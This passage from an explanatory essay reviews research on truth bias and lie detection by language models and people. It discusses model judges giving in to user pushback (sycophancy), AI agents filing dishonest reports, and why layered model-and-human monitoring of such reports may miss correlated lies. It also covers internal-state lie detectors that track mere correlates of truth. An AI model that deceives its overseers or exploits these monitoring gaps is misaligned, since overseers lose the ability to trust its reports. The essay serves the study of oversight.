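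Models trained to reason also seem less inclined to assume that statements are true. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites truth-bias rates of 67 to 99 per cent in early models, and a 2025 comparison in which reasoning models averaged 59.3 per cent, lower than non-reasoning models. The other experiments show that a lower rate does not necessarily mean a model detects lies more reliably.

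The paper's own experiments concern sycophancy, or agreeing to please the user. Giving in under pressure lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, and reasoning models gave in about as much as other models. A model judge could therefore reach the right verdict and then abandon it when the user objects.

### Shallow reading or missing cues

A low score is evidence of shallow reading only if a careful reader could have done better. One rough check is to train a classifier on some of the texts and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeds where a language model without that training fails, the texts contain information the model did not use.

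By this check, the arguments about beliefs contain little that anyone could use to detect deception. Classifiers trained on them did about as well as chance, and Velutharambath and colleagues found that none of the linguistic cues they measured was significantly related to deception. They suggest that people trying to persuade use the same techniques whether or not they believe what they write. They also caution that other cues might exist, and that lies with more at stake might be easier to detect.

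On other collections, the trained classifiers did much better. Llama 3.1 classified 92 per cent of hotel reviews correctly after Miah and colleagues trained it on such reviews, compared with 63 per cent when they only gave it examples in the prompt. However, paid writers wrote the fake reviews and ordinary customers wrote the real ones, so the classifier may have learned to tell these two groups apart, which would not help it detect a dishonest customer. In Velutharambath and colleagues' comparison, language that scored as more authentic was associated with honesty in opinion pieces but with deception in personal stories.

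The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how carefully the models read. Mistral's contradictory explanations are better evidence of a shallow judgment, because the model could have determined from general knowledge that camels do not store water in their humps.

None of these three studies of deceptive text varied length or complexity while keeping everything else the same. Velutharambath and colleagues' collections range from single sentences averaging 9 tokens to arguments averaging about 90, but they also differ in topic, task and writers. An experiment on load would need to add material to honest and dishonest versions of the same text, with a contradiction that reveals which version is dishonest. If the added material made a model call both versions honest more often, load would have increased its truth bias. If this happened only with the dishonest version, the model would be missing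 the contradiction.

### Why a second check may add little

Suppose that a model screens an AI agent's reports for dishonesty and a person then reads them too. The argument that the second check adds little has five premises:

1. Dishonest reports are usually plausible.
2. The model tends to accept plausible reports.
3. The person also tends to accept plausible reports.
4. The same reports mislead both of them, more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance.
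5. The person has no information about the agent's conduct beyond the report.

If all five are true, the person will catch few of the lies that the model misses. The fourth premise determines how few. If the model misses a share m of the lies, the person misses a share p, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share missed by both = m × p + r × √(m(1 − m) × p(1 − p))

Suppose two checks each miss 40 lies in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 16, so the second check catches 24 of the 40 lies the first one missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28. If the correlation is 1, both miss the same 40, so the second check catches none of them.

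The first premise has some support from the persuasive arguments that no classifier could sort, though it may not hold for every lie, since some contain obvious errors. The second holds for several models under simple prompts, but the wide range in Markowitz and Levine's results shows that instructions can change this. Capability may matter too, since in *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024), a fixed assertion that an answer was correct or incorrect easily misled a small Llama 2 model but was much less effective on GPT-3.5. The third premise has the best support, because truth bias is among the most replicated findings in research on human lie detection.

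The evidence for the fourth premise is indirect. People and models find some of the same kinds of sentence difficult, but the experiments that showed this did not involve lies. Similar average accuracy is not enough to establish the premise, because two judges who are each right 54 per cent of the time can make their mistakes on different texts. To test it, researchers would need to have people and models judge the same statements, then compare the number of lies both missed with the number expected by chance.

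### When people overrule a correct accusation

The argument holds only if a second check can't do harm, but people can reject correct accusations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten statements each about events such as operations and car accidents. Each statement came with a verdict from what participants believed was an AI lie detector. The experimenters had invented the verdicts, making them correct 89 per cent of the time for one group and 54 per cent for the other.

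People's answers were converted to a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly honest). The AI's verdicts averaged about 25 when it called a statement a lie and 75 when it called one honest. People's answers averaged about 44 after an accusation, 19 points closer to honest than the AI's verdict, and about 70 after a verdict of honesty, only 5 points closer to a lie. The accusations influenced people but mostly left them undecided.

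People's answers also differed more from the AI's when it made an accusation more confidently. This is partly because of the scale, since someone who ignored the AI and always answered 55 would differ by 20 points from a hesitant accusation at 35 and by 50 points from a confident one at 5.

The more accurate of the two AIs rated a randomly chosen honest statement higher than a randomly chosen lie 90 per cent of the time. The people who saw its verdicts did so 76 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. With the less accurate AI, the figures were 54 per cent for the AI and 57 per cent for the people, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, an algorithm was right 69 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing when people could overrule it.

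Loconte and colleagues attribute the rejections partly to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies, and also point to truth-default theory and the social cost of calling someone a liar. None of these explanations involves misreading the statement, so making the text easier to read might not help. People might also be less reluctant to accuse an AI agent than a person describing a car accident, but this experiment did not test that.

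The participants had only a story and an unexplained verdict, so they could not check either. The fifth premise is the easiest to change, because whoever designs the check can give the person other evidence. According to Levine's theory, evidence and confessions are the best ways to detect lies, and a person who opens the test log does not have to rely on how honest the agent's report sounds. Detectors that examine a model's internal states are another possible source of evidence, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them track things that only correlate with truth, such as whether the model is following its instructions.
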